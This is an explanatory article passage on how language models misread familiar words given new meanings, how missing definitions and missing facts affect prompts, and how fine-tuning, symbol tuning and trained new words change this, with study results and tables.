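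Asking the model to define the word before using it may be a better check. Casanova and colleagues compared each model's explanation of a term with the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label that dataset more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets). This is a correlation across models, so it does not show that switching to a word the model already defines as intended would improve its answers.

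### When the definition is missing

A model may also never receive the definition, because software that searches long documents often passes it only a few passages. In searches of commercial contracts, Wu and Xiao found that the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29 to 44 percent of the time. One contract used "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an attached list, but a clause elsewhere about reporting misuse of the Trademarks did not mention this limit.

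To measure the effect, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote multiple-choice questions that depended on them. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers without the definitions.

| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

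Models did better with invented words than with redefined ones, probably because an invented word forces them to rely on the surrounding text. This is another reason to use neutral keywords when a command might appear far from its definition. But the invented and redefined words were tested with different questions, so word choice may not explain the whole gap.

Repeating a question was a poor way to find these errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. Taking the majority answer corrected only 38 percent of the errors. On the redefined words, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

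A definition added to a prompt has to come from the source document. Adding the original definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 70 to 97 percent. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of the term without seeing the source, it scored only 71 percent, because the explanation corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong.

Definitions helped less with real contracts. They raised GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 78.7 to 84.0 percent on 1,500 questions, correcting 163 of its 320 errors but turning 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some definitions referred to other parts of the contract that the model had not seen. Faulty questions may account for other errors, because models had drafted the questions and the answers. One of the researchers checked 27 questions from across the study, most of them already in doubt, and found 14 invalid or unsupported by the source.

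### Missing information and word choice

A study of beginners' coding prompts suggests that leaving out information can do more harm than choosing an imprecise word. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, examined 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a few examples of what a function should return and had to describe the function well enough for a model to write it. One student explained how to add up a grocery bill with sales tax, but the code failed until the prompt also asked for the total to be rounded to two decimal places.

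The researchers listed the facts a model needed for each problem. Students' last prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time when they contained all of these facts and 40 percent of the time when at least one was missing. Students who kept getting the same wrong results had usually left out a fact, and most of their edits only reworded what they had already written.

Lucchetti and colleagues tested word choice separately by replacing technical terms in students' prompts and running the edited prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Correcting the students' terms did not reliably improve the success rate. Some replacements lowered it on both models, such as changing "return" to "print" or "display", or "list" to "set". The change to "set" lowered it the most. These substitutes are misleading keywords because they mean something different in programming from the words they replaced.

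The evidence about wording is stronger than the evidence about missing facts. The researchers changed the words, so the wording results show cause and effect. They did not add or remove facts, and students who left facts out may have written weaker prompts in other ways. The original model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, is also long obsolete. Even so, it makes sense to check first that a prompt contains every necessary fact, then replace any word that already names a different operation, and not spend long choosing between harmless synonyms.

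### Training models to accept new meanings

Some developers can also fine-tune the model, but ordinary fine-tuning may strengthen a word's old meaning. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on correctly labelled texts, and both models improved at the usual task. When given swapped definitions, however, the fine-tuned models gave the original label 5 to 29 points more often than they had before fine-tuning. The rate at which they followed the new definitions changed by −4 to +2 points.

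Symbol tuning, which Google introduced in 2023, trains a model on prompts with no instructions and with labels unrelated to the task, so the model has to learn each label's meaning from the examples. Google used 22 datasets and about 30,000 arbitrary labels to train Flan-PaLM models, which are now obsolete. The next table shows accuracy on 11 new tasks when the prompt did include instructions.

| Model | Training | Ordinary labels (percent) | Arbitrary labels (percent) | Familiarity loss (points) |
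|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Before symbol tuning | 63.9 | 42.4 | 21.5 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | After | 57.6 | 58.2 | −0.6 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Before | 74.3 | 57.0 | 17.3 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | After | 75.5 | 71.4 | 4.1 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Before | 82.2 | 70.7 | 11.5 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | After | 84.4 | 80.0 | 4.4 |

Symbol tuning removed most of the familiarity loss, though it lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary labels. Learning to use meaningless labels also partly taught the models to override misleading ones. Their accuracy with flipped labels rose by 26 to 34 points, even though the training had included no flipped labels. They had started far below chance on that test, however, so the gain brought them only to about chance on average.

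Another method gives the model a new word instead of a new meaning for an old one. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model. They trained only each new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model's input. For one word, the training data paired requests that used it to describe the desired answer with single-sentence replies, so the word came to mean "single-sentence".

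They tested seven such words, for qualities such as short, flattering or deliberately wrong answers. On average, using the word moved the model's replies 92 percent of the way from its normal behavior to the behavior in the training examples. The exception was a word for long answers, which moved replies only 36 percent of the way. Defining a new word with ten examples in the prompt worked far less well for Gemma but quite well for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may not need the extra training.

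A new word has no old meaning to interfere with the one it is given, so in principle this method avoids conflict loss. Hewitt and colleagues did not compare it with redefining a familiar word, and their words controlled the style of an answer, not a procedure such as reversing a list. The method requires access to the model's weights and about 2,000 training examples per word.

The same study found that a familiar word can have an effect few people would expect. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its new word for single-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". They then asked the unmodified model to "give me a lack answer", and its replies shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16. The phrase also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. It is therefore a good idea to test important command words before relying on them.
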